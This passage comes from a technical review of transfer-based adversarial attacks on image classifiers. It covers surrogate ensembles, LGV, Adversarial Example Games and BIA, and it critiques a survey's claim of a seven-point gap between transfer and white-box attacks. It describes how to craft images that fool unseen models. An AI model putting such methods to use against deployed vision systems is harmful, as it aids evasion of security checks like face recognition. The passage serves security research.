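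The result fits poorly with a theory in which the attacker only has to sample faithfully from the distribution of possible targets. All 40 sets of weights come from one training run, and together they classify unaltered pictures less accurately than the original model (70.8% against 76.1%). They look like worse samples of what the defender's training would produce than the cSGLD models do. But with a similar amount of training, the same target architecture and the same budget, attacks using them succeeded 95.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the cSGLD models, although the two studies used different samples of pictures.

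Gubri and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the loss. An attack on an ordinary model tends to climb a tall, narrow peak. The target has a similar peak in a slightly different place, so a picture at the top of the surrogate's peak can miss the target's altogether. If the peak is broad, the target's loss on the picture stays high despite a small shift between the models.

Their measurements fit this account. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights was 558 for an ordinary model and 30 for the mean of the saved weights, and images made with the saved models lay in wider regions of high loss. Flatness alone is not enough, since the saved models transferred less well when used one at a time. The variety among them also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with random variation around the mean weights, success against the ResNet-50 target was 90.2%.

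The plain average over K copies is a starting point for measuring the gap. Its guarantee applies only to an unlimited number of copies and a perfect search. With a handful of copies, a smoother surrogate can do considerably better, so a study that attacks a few retrained copies with ordinary PGD may overstate how much an attacker loses by not having the weights.

### How many surrogates are enough

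The linear example suggests that a few copies should bring most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues compared ensembles containing one independently trained model per architecture with ensembles containing four. Each ensemble covered four architectures, none of them the target's. At a budget of 4/255, going from one model per architecture to four raised success from 87.0% to 96.5% against a PreResNet-110, whose close relative PreResNet-164 was in the ensemble, and from 74.8% to 89.2% against a WideResNet.

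Larger ensembles usually consist of public models, which cost an attacker nothing to train. Liu and colleagues collected 64 ImageNet models of many architectures and attacked random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Their attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, and the seven models they aimed to fool had different architectures from the surrogates. They found that the success rate followed

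success rate = a · log T + C

where T is again the number of surrogates, and a and C depend on the target model and the chosen wrong class. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The line has to bend eventually, because success cannot exceed 100%.

Yang and colleagues saw it bend. They worked with untargeted attacks and a larger budget of 16/255, and averaged the success rate over eight targets, four of them defended. Their selective ensemble attack draws four surrogates at random from a collection at every step, so it benefits from a large collection at the cost of a small one. With the standard momentum attack and ten steps, the results were:

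| Surrogates | Cost per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 4 models | 72.6% |
| Four drawn from 20 at every step | 4 models | 88.4% |
| All 20 at every step | 20 models | 93.2% |

Drawing four models at random recovered about three quarters of the benefit of using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 4 to 40 models, still drawing four at a time, the attack's success rose quickly up to about 20 models and slowly after that.

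This is consistent with the logarithmic law. A targeted attack with half the budget starts from a much lower success rate, so it has more room to improve than an untargeted attack that already succeeds on nine pictures in ten. The number 20 therefore applies only to one combination of goal, budget and targets, and an attacker with another combination might stop earlier or later.

It also concerns surrogates with different architectures, and an attacker who can retrain the target should need fewer surrogates. With public models, each new architecture may have a weakness that the unknown target shares but the earlier surrogates lacked. Retrained copies differ only in their seeds, so each new copy mainly averages out noise. In the linear example, ten copies come within four points of the limit when s² = 1. cSGLD shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where its success rate rose from 76.6% after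 the first cycle to 87.2% by the end of the second, but any gains beyond six cycles were too small to distinguish from noise. Gubri and colleagues suspect that the later samples were too closely related to the earlier ones, and suggest combining several separate runs.

Liu and colleagues found that as they added surrogates to build very large ensembles, the gradients increasingly cancelled, until their average was close to zero and the standard momentum attack stopped making progress. They avoided this with an attack that favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree. In the linear example the average can't vanish, because it always includes m, however many copies the attacker adds. Gradients would be expected to cancel in this way if models with different architectures share only a small m, as the cosine of 0.006 also suggests. Copies from one training function should have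 more in common and conflict less, though neither study tested this.

### One surrogate and a hundred targets

For an attacker, the most pessimistic evidence about retrained surrogates comes from Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*. They object to measuring transfer by average success rates, because some attackers need one particular altered picture to fool one particular target. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, gets one attempt and, in their view, would not accept even an 80% chance of success.

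Their main experiments give the attacker everything except the seed. For CIFAR-10, they trained 101 VGG-19 networks that differed only in their initial weights, then used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. They made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 100 test pictures and recorded which targets each of the 10,000 examples fooled. A similar experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a smaller network, 1,000 pictures and 100,000 adversarial examples.

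Although the attacker knew the architecture, the data and the whole training procedure, an average example fooled only 36% of the targets on CIFAR-10 and 8% on MNIST. The figures fell to 23% and 2% when the target also had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate.

How they made the examples explains much of this. They used their own white-box version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the boundary between two classes, partly because its results lie very close to that boundary. Such an example only just fools the surrogate, so it fails if the target's boundary is slightly further from the original picture. An attack that uses the whole budget goes well past the surrogate's boundary, so its examples can still fool a target whose boundary is somewhat different. Demontis and colleagues use maximum-confidence attacks, which push as far as the budget allows, because these transfer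 better than minimum-distance attacks, which stop as soon as the label changes.

The linear example shows how much this can matter. With s² = 1 and one copy, the target's loss rises half as much as the surrogate's. Suppose both models change their answer after the same rise in loss. An attack that stops at the surrogate's boundary then produces only half the necessary rise on the target and always fails. If the full budget allows four times the necessary rise on the surrogate, using all of it produces twice the necessary rise on the target, and the attack always succeeds, although the two models are no more similar than before.

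The 8% and 36% are therefore weak evidence about the gap, which compares attacks that both use the full budget. For a rough comparison, the CIFAR-10 attacks by Gubri and colleagues that reached 76.6% after one cSGLD cycle used their full budget of 4/255, although on a different architecture. Katzir and Elovici also used only one surrogate to make each example, so their results don't measure what averaging over copies would have added.

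### Can the attacker predict success?

Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker who does not know a target's weights cannot practically predict whether a given example will fool it. This could be true even if the attack has a high average success rate.

One piece of their evidence comes from a second surrogate, trained like the first but with a different seed. They made pairs of adversarial examples, one on each surrogate, from the same source pictures with the same attack settings, and checked whether both examples in a pair had the same result on each target. The results agreed 80% of the time. The researchers thought this figure overstated the agreement, because many examples fooled no target and so agreed trivially. When they excluded those, agreement fell to 27%.

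Neither percentage means much without a baseline for chance agreement. If both sets of examples had fooled 36% of targets, independently of each other, they would have agreed about 54% of the time. The observed agreement was 80%, so the source picture and the attack settings help predict the result. The exclusion removes cases where the surrogates agreed and keeps every case where they disagreed, so the percentage had to fall.

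More importantly, the two examples in a pair are different pictures. The comparison shows that starting from another surrogate may produce an example with a different result against the target, but it doesn't show that the result for a finished example is unpredictable. An attacker with the training function can estimate a finished example's chance of success by training extra copies, keeping them out of the attack, and counting how many the example fools. This works because the target comes from the same distribution as the copies.

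The paper's CIFAR-10 figures suggest that such a test would work well. Across examples, the share of the 100 targets fooled had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.48, which would require every share to be exactly 0 or 1. The shares must therefore cluster near 0 and 1, so most examples fooled either nearly all of the targets or hardly any.

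The figures also give a rough limit on how often an attacker would wrongly predict whether an example fools a given target. The variance of a single outcome is 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. Differences between examples account for 0.45², or about 0.20, which leaves only 0.03 for differences between targets. An attacker who knew what share of targets each example fools, and always predicted the likelier outcome, would be wrong about 6% of the time at most, compared with 36% for one who always predicted failure. The researchers report that examples which fooled every target were extremely rare, but an example that fools 95 targets out of 100 is still likely to fool another.

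The evidence from the digits is weaker. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so differences between examples explain less than half of the variance. So few examples succeed that always predicting failure would be right 92% of the time.

Most of the predictable variation seems to come from the source picture. Among examples made from the same CIFAR-10 picture, the standard deviation averaged 0.19, compared with 0.45 overall. Some pictures are easy to attack on almost any model the training function produces, and others are hard. An attacker who has many pictures to choose from can pick the easy ones. Someone who needs one specific picture to work, such as a photograph of their own face, has far less choice, but can find out beforehand whether the attack is likely to fail.

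Testing on more held-out copies can make the attacker more confident that an example will transfer, but never certain. If an example fools all of ten held-out copies, the attacker can be 95% confident only that it would fool at least 74% of the models the training function produces. With 100 copies, the figure rises to 97%. An attacker who tries many examples and keeps the one with the best score must test it again on new copies, because some of that score will be luck. Training a hundred copies is affordable for a small CIFAR-10 classifier but expensive for a large ImageNet one.

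The test also depends on having the right training function. In their last experiment, Katzir and Elovici sent the MNIST examples to 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees and work quite differently from neural networks. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the neural networks. But an example's success on neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success on forests, so testing examples on home-made neural networks was a poor way to predict which ones would fool a forest.

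Their warning is sound for attackers who need certainty or who have to guess how the target works. An attacker who can train copies of the target is in a better position, because they can use the copies both to improve the attack and to estimate its chance of success before sending anything to the defender.

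## Attacks learned against a whole family of models

An attacker who uses retrained copies has to run a new search for every picture. The attacker can instead train a generator, a network that takes a picture and outputs an altered version within the budget. Training the generator takes a lot of computation, but each adversarial example then needs only one pass through it.

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) train a generator to fool every classifier in a family, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker knows which family the target belongs to and has pictures similar to its training data, but can't see its weights or query it.

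### A game between a generator and a classifier

The attacker trains the generator against a representative classifier from the family. Training adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, and adjusts the classifier to label the altered pictures correctly. The objective is

max over g of min over f in F of E[L(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

Here g is the generator, f is the representative classifier, and F is the family. The random input z lets the generator alter the same picture in different ways. E is the average over pictures and values of z. The generator must keep every alteration within the budget.

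The attacker chooses g first, and the minimum is then the loss of the classifier in F that resists g best. This is a more cautious measure than the average loss over retrained copies, because the minimum can never be higher than the average.

It can also be too cautious. The most resistant network in a large family is one that has learned from altered pictures, whereas an undefended target has learned only from ordinary ones. Bose and colleagues therefore add the classifier's loss on a reference set of unaltered pictures, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda):

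max over g of min over f in F of E[L(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ · E_ref[L(f(x), y)]

When λ is zero, the classifier only has to resist the generator. As λ grows, accuracy on ordinary pictures matters more, and at very large values the generator is in effect attacking an ordinary surrogate. In the experiments, the strongest attacks required a value above zero.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the generator reduces the picture to features and uses them to draw one of ten categories at random. This category may serve as a wrong class to aim for. The generator then uses the features, the category and the correct label to compute a change to the picture. On each batch of pictures, the generator is updated up to 20 times, stopping early if it fools the classifier, before the classifier's weights change.

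The attacks were consistently strongest when the researchers also trained the representative classifier adversarially. The researchers suggest that a robust classifier gives the generator more useful gradients. As with the 40 sets of weights in LGV, a surrogate that imitated the target less closely produced stronger attacks.

### How knowledge shrinks the family

Whatever the attacker learns about the target rules out some members of F. Knowing the architecture might reduce the family from all image classifiers to all DenseNets. Knowing the data lets the attacker use the λ term to rule out DenseNets that do badly on similar pictures. An attacker who knows the training method can train the representative classifier with the same optimiser and regularisation, which steers it towards models the defender would have produced. If the attacker knows the whole training function and the data but not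 the seed, the family contains only the models that different seeds can produce.

In the white-box case, F contains only the target, so there is nothing to minimise over and the attacker maximises the target's loss.

Bose and colleagues prove that shrinking the family never lowers the loss that the best generator can guarantee, because that guarantee is the lowest loss across the family, and removing classifiers cannot reduce it. They illustrate this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The guaranteed loss was higher when the family contained only straight-line boundaries than when it also contained curved ones. The best alteration moved every point in a class by the same amount against straight lines, but pushed the tips of the crescents closer together against curves.

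### What the equilibrium guarantees

The paper's main theorem states that, under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. The game then has an equilibrium, which is a generator g* and a classifier f* that neither side can improve on alone. The conditions are:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is.
- The measure of distance between pictures is convex, as the l-infinity norm is.
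- The family is convex, so mixing the outputs of any two members in any proportion gives another member.
- The generator can be any function that stays within the budget.

At the equilibrium of the game without the λ term, a white-box attacker gains nothing from seeing f* before choosing an attack, because no attack computed with the weights of f* can raise its average loss above the level that g* already reaches. g* causes at least as high a loss on every other member of the family as on f*, but a white-box attack on those members may do better than g*. An ordinary target is almost certainly one of these other members, so the theorem doesn't show that its gap is zero.

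Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet-18s generally gives a function that no single ResNet-18 can compute, so the family isn't convex. The set of models that one training function produces has the same problem. The generator is also a network of limited size, so it can't represent every possible alteration. Even if an equilibrium existed, alternating gradient steps aren't guaranteed to find it. Bose and colleagues prove the theorem only for convex families, but they argue that networks are still good candidates for approximating the equilibrium, because large networks can closely match almost any function and form a nearly convex set.

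Logistic regression is one of these. It sorts pictures into two classes, +1 and −1, according to the sign of w·x, the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. The equilibrium classifier has the weights w* that minimise

E[log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))]

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Provided that none of the weights in w* is zero, the optimal attack is

g*(x, y) = x − y ε sign(w*)

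Every picture in a class shifts by the same amount, which brings the two classes' averages closer together. The generator needs no randomness here, although it generally does.

Suppose w* is (2, −1), ε is 0.25, and a picture in class +1 has only two values, (0.5, 0.4). The classifier's score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is positive and therefore correct. The attack lowers the first value and raises the second, giving (0.25, 0.65) and a score of −0.15, so the classifier gets the picture wrong.

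Now suppose the attacker sends the same picture to a target with weights (1, −3). These have the same signs as w*, so the alteration is the one a white-box attacker would choose, and the gap is zero. If the target's weights are (2, 1), one sign differs, and the alteration lowers the score by only 0.25, whereas a white-box attack would lower it by 0.75. An attacker who knows only the signs of a linear classifier's weights can attack it as well as a white-box attacker could.

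### Momentum, input diversity and skip gradients

Bose and colleagues compare their generator mainly with attacks that adjust each picture on a single surrogate. Three of these became standard ways to stop an attack from fitting the surrogate too closely:

- *Momentum* comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. At each step, the attack scales the new gradient to a standard size, adds it to a decaying total of the earlier ones, and follows the signs of the total.
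- *Input diversity*, the random resizing and padding described earlier, comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They transform the picture with a set probability at each step, so that the alteration has to work on many versions of it.
- *The skip-gradient method* comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*. Many networks have skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the output, and the attack shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the blocks so that the part from the skip connections counts for more.

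Xie and colleagues tested momentum and input diversity on 5,000 ImageNet images that every tested model originally classified correctly. They used Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 15/255.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Many small steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| With input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
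| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

Taking many small steps made the white-box attack far stronger but the transfer attack weaker. Adding momentum and input diversity more than made up for the loss in transfer success. The white-box attack on Inception v4 succeeded 99.9% of the time, so using both techniques cut the gap between white-box and transfer success on that model from 85 percentage points to 36.

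The skip-gradient method brought a similar improvement. When Wu and colleagues used a DenseNet-201 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it raised the success rate against Inception v3 from 36.0% to 65.5% of the pictures that were originally classified correctly. The method can't work on networks without skip connections, such as VGG-16.

These attacks are no longer the strongest available. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, pictures made with momentum fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. GRA, a newer gradient attack, fooled them 84.6% and 46.3% of the time. Some published methods failed to beat established baselines in these tests, and Wang and colleagues concluded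 that some earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

### Results on undefended CIFAR-10 models

Bose and colleagues used a budget of 0.03125, almost the same as 8/255. In their first CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker knew that the target was a ResNet-18 but didn't have its training pictures. They divided the data into random splits of 10,000 pictures, trained a classifier on part of each split, and used one classifier to attack the others. The generator's success rate was 87.0%, compared with 84.0% for momentum with input diversity, 60.5% for the skip-gradient method and 56.8% for momentum alone. Bose and colleagues don't report the targets' error rates on unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how many of the successes are pictures that the targets would have got wrong anyway.

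In the second experiment, the attacker had the target's training data but usually not its architecture. The researchers trained ten models of each of five architectures. The table shows the targets' error rates on all pictures when the surrogate was a ResNet-18.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% |
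| Momentum | 74.6% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| Skip-gradient | 79.5% | 68.4% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| Momentum with input diversity | 90.2% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial Example Games | 97.1% | 93.8% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 88.4% |

Against other ResNet-18s, the generator caused an error rate of 97.1%, so a white-box attack could do better by at most 2.9 points. On the pictures that the targets classified correctly without an attack, its success rate was at least 96.7%. The Wide ResNets were the hardest to fool, with an error rate of 80.2% on all pictures and a success rate of at least 78.8% on the originally correct ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 surrogates, and error rates across all pairs of different architectures ranged from 80.2% to 97.3%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum summarize these results as an average of 92.62%, using the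 highest error rate for each target from any surrogate of a different architecture. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the error rates were only 21.6% to 52.2%.

The comparison probably favors the generator. The other attacks used a single fixed surrogate, whereas the generator trained against a classifier that kept changing, which gives it some of the benefit of an ensemble. Bose and colleagues didn't compare it with an attack on several retrained copies. They gave the other attacks a generous 100 steps, but took most of their remaining settings from papers on ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger. Another baseline smooths the gradient to make an attack less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. It raised the error rate on Wide ResNets from 6.8% to only 14.0%, which suggests that the settings didn't suit CIFAR-10.

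The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution. When the surrogate and the targets were all Wide ResNets and the attacker had the full training data, momentum with or without input diversity reached 99.9%, the skip-gradient method reached 99.6%, and the more elaborate generator reached 98.5%. A white-box attack could therefore have beaten a simple attack on one model with the right architecture and data by at most 0.1 points.

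These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the appendix, momentum attacks crafted on a Wide ResNet fooled ResNet-18s 86.0% of the time, but in the table above, attacks crafted on another ResNet-18 did so only 74.6% of the time. Wide ResNets may be much better surrogates, or the two experiments may have differed in some setting. Either way, the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack.

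In another CIFAR-10 experiment in the appendix, the attacker also knew the architecture. APGD-CE succeeded 97.5% of the time, but FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, succeeded only 10.4% of the time. This supports the earlier explanation that Katzir and Elovici's figures were low because an example that barely fools the surrogate usually fails on the target.

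The appendix also shows that a generator specialised for one architecture can do much worse on another. The specialised version reached 98.5% on Wide ResNets but only 40.8% on VGG-16, while a newer, more general version reached 81.1% and 86.2%, respectively. An attacker would do better with the general version unless they were sure the target was a Wide ResNet.

### Disrupting the middle of the network

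Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, also train a generator, but theirs is meant to fool classifiers whose training data and even classes the attacker doesn't know. Attacking a surrogate's final answer works poorly for this because the last layers are specific to the surrogate's own task. The middle layers detect more general features, such as textures and parts of objects, which other classifiers are likely to use too.

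Their method, known as BIA, trains the generator to minimise

cos(f_L(x′), f_L(x))

where f_L(x) is the output of a chosen middle layer L for the original picture and f_L(x′) is its output for the altered one. The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction, so lowering it makes the surrogate's internal description of the picture as different as possible. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and the generator needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues trained each generator for a single pass over ImageNet's training pictures, with a budget of 10/255.

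The method has two optional modules. The normalisation module randomly changes the brightness and contrast of pictures before they enter the surrogate, to imitate data from other sources. It replaces each picture x with σ(x − μ′)/σ′ + μ, where μ and σ are ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ are random. The domain module averages the middle layer's feature maps into one, which tends to highlight the main object. It then gives the highlighted areas more weight in the cosine, so that a few unrepresentative feature maps matter less.

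On ImageNet itself, the attacker has the target's training data and lacks only its architecture and weights. Averaging the published results over the six models other than the surrogate gives the following success rates on all pictures:

| Attack | DenseNet-169 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60.4% | 54.8% |
| Momentum with input diversity | 87.5% | 78.9% |
| BIA | 87.0% | 71.3% |
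| BIA with domain module | 92.0% | 77.3% |
| BIA with normalisation module | 92.1% | 79.4% |

The targets get about a quarter of the pictures wrong without any attack, so a 92% error rate on all pictures means that the attack fools the target on at least 89% of those it originally classified correctly. Basic BIA is no better than momentum with input diversity, and BIA's advantage with the DenseNet-169 surrogate comes from its two added modules. Changing the surrogate from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 helps BIA more than either module does, by 13 to 16 points.

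Neither module is best against every target. With the DenseNet-169 surrogate, the domain module left ResNet-152 with 5.9% accuracy and Inception v3 with 26.5%, while the normalisation module left them with 13.3% and 14.2%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's average of 93.48% uses the better result for each of five targets, but a transfer attacker wouldn't know in advance which module to use.

To test the method without ImageNet data, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on 5,794 pictures of birds, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. Basic BIA cut the ImageNet models' average accuracy from 74.2% on unaltered pictures to 44.2%. Adding the normalisation module lowered it to 39.4%, and adding the domain module instead lowered it to 37.2%, which means the best attack made the models misclassify about half of the pictures they had originally got right. With ImageNet data, the DenseNet-169 surrogate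 and the domain module, average accuracy over the same seven models was 7.3%, although one of the seven was the surrogate. The difference can't all be due to the missing data, because the bird experiment also used another surrogate and a far smaller training set.

How much an attacker loses by not having the target's data depends on how much the target's images differ from the attacker's. Generators trained on ImageNet with DenseNet-169 and the domain module cut the average accuracy of classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft from 90.9% to 20.8% without using any of their data. The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where even the best combination of surrogate and module only cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10's images have a much lower resolution than ImageNet's, and that its classifier normalises them differently, while the classifiers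 for birds, cars and aircraft use ImageNet's normalisation.

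## The comparison behind the claim of a seven-point gap

The main evidence for the claim that the gap is small comes from the averages of 92.62% for Adversarial Example Games on CIFAR-10 and 93.48% for BIA on ImageNet. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared these averages with published white-box results and concluded that transfer attacks with information about the target's data and training can be "almost on par with white-box attacks". They put the difference on CIFAR-10 at 7.3 percentage points.

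Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared success rates published by the attacks' inventors and ran no attacks of their own. They collected 83 papers, concentrating on work from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. Nine of the 20 had results for untargeted attacks with small perturbations on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Where two papers reported attacks on the same public model, they compared those results. Otherwise they looked for models of the same architecture and checked how accurate these were on unaltered pictures. If a paper didn't give that accuracy, they took it from another paper and printed the result in italics to mark it as unreliable.

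The best results on undefended models were:

| Dataset | Best transfer attack | Success | Best white-box attack | Success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial Example Games | 92.62% | SSAH | 99.96% | 7.34 points |
| ImageNet | BIA | 93.48% | ATA | 100.0% | 6.52 points |

Each difference is therefore between results from two different papers. The CIFAR-10 transfer attack dates from 2020 and is older than most of the survey's material. The survey had no CIFAR-10 results for newer methods such as LGV, so a stronger transfer attack may already have existed.

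The white-box attack on CIFAR-10 comes from *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022). The paper's full method, SSAH, alters a picture until the network's internal representation of it is closer to that of a very different picture than to that of the original. It confines the changes mostly to edges and fine texture, where people are less likely to notice them. The 99.96% figure comes from a simpler version without this restriction, while SSAH reached 99.94%.

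### A score that squares the success rate

Fenaux and Kerschbaum object to plain success rates because an attack on a poor classifier gets credit for mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. They propose a relative score:

score = (error under attack)² − (error without attack)²

The score runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative if the model gets fewer attacked pictures wrong than unaltered ones. Adversarial Example Games fooled a ResNet-18 on 97.3% of pictures, and the model got 13.1% of unaltered pictures wrong, so the score is 0.973² − 0.131² = 0.947 − 0.017 = 0.930. The average score on the five undefended CIFAR-10 architectures is 0.848, compared with 0.994 for the white-box attack.

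Squaring enlarges differences between high success rates and shrinks differences between low ones. One extra percentage point adds about 0.019 to the score when the success rate is 96%, but only about 0.004 when it is 20%. The 7.3-point difference on CIFAR-10 therefore becomes 0.146, twice what it would be without squaring. The same difference between two attacks on a well-defended model would almost disappear.

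The score also only partly solves the problem it was meant to address. Suppose an attack adds 30 points of error to each of two models. If their original error rates were 5% and 20%, the attack scores 0.35² − 0.05² = 0.12 on the first and 0.50² − 0.20² = 0.21 on the second. The attack does the same damage to both but scores much higher on the worse classifier. Counting success only on pictures that the target originally classified correctly is simpler and avoids this distortion.

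### Where the 92.62% comes from

Bose and colleagues attacked five architectures from three surrogates. The last row of the table gives the highest error rate for each target from a surrogate with a different architecture, and the survey's 92.62% is based on these rates. The last column leaves out targets that share the surrogate's architecture.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | Average, other architectures |
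|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 97.1% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.7% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16 | 97.5% | 96.1% | 85.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Best for each target | 93.8% | 97.3% | 85.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |

A transfer attacker can't try all three surrogates on the target and keep the best. With one surrogate fixed in advance, the average falls to between 88.9% and 91.4%, and the gap from the white-box figure grows to between 8.6 and 11.1 points. Still, the best-of-three result probably doesn't exaggerate what a capable attacker could do, because they could attack all three surrogates together, and earlier results suggest that this would work better than attacking any one alone.

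The gap also varied widely around the average. Even with the most favourable surrogate for each target, the attack fell 2.7 points short of 100% on ResNet-18s and 14.8 points short on Wide ResNets. If the survey had included only Wide ResNets, the claimed gap would have been about fifteen points.

The white-box figure is much less of a problem, although Luo and colleagues measured it on a different network, a ResNet-20 with 7.4% error on unmodified images. PGD and AutoAttack both reached a 100% success rate on it at a budget of 8/255. White-box attacks generally do about as well on undefended CIFAR-10 models, so almost any other white-box attack or undefended target would have given nearly the same figure.

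The gap changes a little more if we count only the pictures that the targets got right before the attack. The error rates in the table also include pictures they already got wrong, which were 10.4% of the total on average. Without those, the survey's chosen results amount to a success rate of at least 91.9%. If a white-box attack fools the targets on all the remaining pictures, the gap is at most about eight points.

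The survey left out the cells that are more relevant to an attacker who knows how the target was trained. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, a white-box attack could have beaten this attack by at most 2.5 to 3.3 points. The seven-point gap applies to an attacker who has the training data but must guess the architecture, so it overstates what this attack loses when the attacker knows both.

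### What the attackers knew about training

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training information is "essential to transferable attacks". Their evidence is a table of what each attacker knew. The transfer attacks in which the attacker knew or guessed the target's architecture appear below, with budgets from the original papers where available.

| Attack and dataset | Had the target's training data? | Training information, according to the survey | Budget | Average success |
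|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Example Games, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Loss and optimiser | About 8/255 | 92.62% |
| Adversarial Example Games, CIFAR-10, known architecture | No, but similar data | Loss and optimiser | About 8/255 | 87.0% |
| BIA, CIFAR-10 | No | Training function | 10/255 | 47.19% |
| BIA, ImageNet | Yes | Training function | 10/255 | 93.48% |
| ATA, ImageNet | Yes | Training function | 1,024 pixels | 79.65% |
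| LGV, ImageNet | Yes | Training function | 4/255 | 72.4% |
| SSAH, ImageNet | No | Training function | 10/255 | 19.14% |

According to the survey, the attacker behind the seven-point claim knew only the loss and the optimiser, not the full training function. Even this may overstate the attacker's knowledge. Bose and colleagues describe training their representative classifier with an optimiser called ExtraAdam and the targets with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a line search to choose the step size, so any success their attack had did not come from copying the defender's optimiser.

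The survey lists only one CIFAR-10 attack, BIA, as having the full training function, and its success rate was 47.19%. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker only ImageNet pictures and classifiers, and their CIFAR-10 target was a public model that someone else had trained. Some algorithm produced the ImageNet surrogates, so the attacker had a training function, but had no information about the one that produced the target. The survey defines the training function as the algorithm that the defender used, so BIA's entry should be empty.

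The same is true of SSAH's transfer result. Luo and colleagues trained a VGG-11 surrogate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and used it to attack a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They assumed no knowledge of the target's training set or architecture. Their attack succeeded 19.14% of the time, compared with 10.20% for random noise.

One of the survey's tables correctly says that this attacker had different data from the target's, but another says that they had the target's training data and more from the same distribution. Fenaux and Kerschbaum then set the result aside, partly because the attack did worse than the others even though the attacker supposedly had more information. The attacker actually had much less, so a low success rate is to be expected.

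Luo and colleagues also tested their attack on three commercial image classifiers whose models and training data they did not know. Using 200 images and a ResNet-152 surrogate trained on ImageNet, they succeeded 18.70% of the time on Microsoft Azure, 37.98% on Tencent Cloud and 36.63% on Baidu AI Cloud. The survey doesn't include these results, and nobody outside the companies could measure the corresponding white-box rates. But these results are closer to what an attacker without training knowledge faces than most entries in the table.

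A more basic difficulty is that all seven entries include some training information. To show that this information is essential, Fenaux and Kerschbaum would need to compare them with attacks that lack it, preferably ones identical in other respects. After removing the two mistaken entries, they would have two attacks without training information, but these also lacked the target's data, so their low success rates can't be attributed to missing training information.

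### Budgets, targets and two misplaced numbers

The ImageNet transfer results in the survey range from 19.14% to 93.48%, although the survey lists the same training information for all of them. Much of this variation comes from differences between the experiments.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that Gubri and colleagues did not specify a budget for LGV, but the LGV paper's appendix gives it as 4/255. Zhang and colleagues used 10/255 for BIA, so BIA could change each colour value by two and a half times as much as LGV could. ATA could change up to 1,024 pixels by any amount, which isn't comparable with either budget. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect that BIA beat LGV and ATA partly because its method is better and partly because the norms and budgets differed, but published results cannot separate these explanations.

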